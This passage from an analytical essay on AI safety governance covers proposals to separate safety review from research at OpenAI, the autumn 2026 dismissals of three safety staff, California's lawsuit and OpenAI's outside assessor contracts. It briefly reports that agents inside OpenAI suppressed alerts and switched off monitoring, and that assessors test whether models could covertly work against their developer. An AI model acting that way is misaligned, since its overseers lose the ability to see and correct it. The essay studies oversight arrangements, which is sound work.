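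An AI developer could copy the control over exceptions more easily than the standards. Shuttle engineers could compare foam damage with a written specification that allowed none. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so an independent authority would have much less to enforce. The authority would have to write more specific requirements before it could refuse exceptions to them.

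### Dividing the safety staff

This evidence favours moving a small part of the safety organisation out of research. Engineers who shape training rewards, build monitors or secure test environments should stay close to researchers. A smaller group would set pass marks, interpret unclear results and review safety cases. It would report to an executive who has no training run or launch to deliver, and it would need direct access to the board.

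The European code already bars one executive from both monitoring risk management and running research. Glaese's combined job could conflict with that rule if OpenAI gave her the monitoring role, but OpenAI can avoid this by assigning the role to someone else.

The review group would also need a budget that grows with its task, unlike Superalignment's fixed pledge. A company could set aside, say, 1% of the computing power of every frontier training run for reviewers to use as they choose. The right percentage is uncertain. Research managers could not cut the reviewers' share when they were short of machines.

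The group could borrow researchers for a year at a time to keep its knowledge current. Their next manager should not be someone whose model they reviewed, or reviewers would again depend on the people whose work they review. This rule would be hard to follow in a small company where everyone works on the same model, so such a company might need outside reviewers.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

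A reviewer with a good reporting line can still be afraid to speak. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day.

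The three deny misconduct. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak saying that OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow the policies as they were at the time.

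Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to that inbox for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and her mail program mixed the two inboxes. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about Astra's monitorability to The Information.

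OpenAI says an internal investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and it told Fortune of a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. In the statement that Financial Express printed in full, the research leaders describe a "significant breach of trust" that goes beyond what the three disclosed in their letter. They say the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns, that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising them, and that it remains "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also say the company generally keeps employment matters private and that a public argument would not resolve the dispute.

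Public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not specified the violations, so the three cannot answer them in public, but a company can have proper reasons to keep such details confidential. OpenAI's claim that it tolerates disagreement has some support, since the three mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to pace frontier development. But signing a petition is safer than discussing an unfinished investigation with an outsider, which Korbak says is why he lost his job.

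The dismissals could make other staff more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds. An engineer who does not know what the three did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organisations, which it could do without discussing anyone's dismissal. California's whistleblower law would not replace such guidance, because it covers reports to authorities and certain colleagues, and an ordinary technical conversation with METR may be neither.

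Moving safety out of research would not have solved this problem by itself, because by Korbak's account it was the head of safety who told him that the company no longer trusted him. Schuett proposes a different remedy in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, arguing that internal auditors who report to the board could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. An auditor could examine the confidential evidence against a dismissed researcher and tell the board whether it supported the dismissal.

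David Robinson's public criticism is a different kind of case, since he chose to resign.

### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He blames the Hugging Face attack on a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

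Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the state is seeking financial penalties. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

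OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office.

These remain allegations. Even if a court accepts the one about culture, that will not show that the July merger was a mistake, because the breach began within a day of the merger news. If the lawsuit leads the parties to exchange internal messages, the public could still eventually learn whether safety staff asked for more protection before the tests and who turned them down.

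### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The timing was probably coincidental, since the company had said on 9 October that it was finalising the contracts. According to OpenAI, outside teams had tested its models since GPT-4, with access to early versions before release. The new agreements extend this work to training and internal use.

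| Assessor | What it examines | Time and main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
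| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, show how a company and an assessor can share control over a report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so.

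It is useful to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm three statements about internal use, because readers then know where to be suspicious, even without knowing what the statements were. But this arrangement depends on somebody making the statements first. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter an employee who wants to complain about a manager.

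Critics compare these terms with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

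thezvi has a more basic objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. An internal auditor would start there. Apollo may find that a model behaves well without ever learning whether managers ignored a warning about the previous one.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. According to ITPro, this can include source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the September 2026 White House accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments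 of its safety controls.

Some of the critics' complaints apply to the whole field. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, but each developer decided which of its private information METR could publish. A company is unlikely to let outsiders publish its trade secrets. The harder problem is stopping it from using confidentiality to hide a bad result, which Apollo's terms partly address.

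The assessors also differ in how much they depend on OpenAI for resources. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Goodfire is much more like a contractor, and thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Given the Gujarat results, an assessor would be more trustworthy if someone other than OpenAI chose it and could repeat part of its work.

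More time and better tools also matter. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach were at first allowed only two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo's four months are a large improvement. METR now has access to checkpoints, monitoring records and samples of the model's work from the run it is studying, and it can set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

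Outside assessors can replace part of an independent review team because OpenAI does not control their promotions and would find it harder to suppress a critical report from them than an internal memo. But they cannot stop a run, they see only what their contracts allow, and OpenAI can decline to renew those contracts. The dismissed researchers had feared OpenAI would use their case to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, but on terms that all three consider a retreat from Altman's promise.

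### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did, and Altman made his promise in response. The Wall Street Journal has since reported that Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff such access to its offices and internal tools. That sounds broader than OpenAI's agreements, particularly if the tools include staff messages. But OpenAI's promise sounded equally broad in September, before it was written into four contracts. A proper comparison would require Anthropic's terms on redaction, interviews and the choice of assessors.

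Anthropic has also combined research and safety oversight in one person. In October 2024 it named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 policy, the officer approved training and deployment decisions, so a senior scientist held the company's strongest formal safety power. Kaplan would have known about early training choices and had the rank to block them, which is what Chen hopes to achieve at OpenAI. He would also sometimes have had to judge work he was partly responsible for. Outsiders with good access are more useful in such a company, because they are more likely than the person who approves a model to find fault with how it was made.
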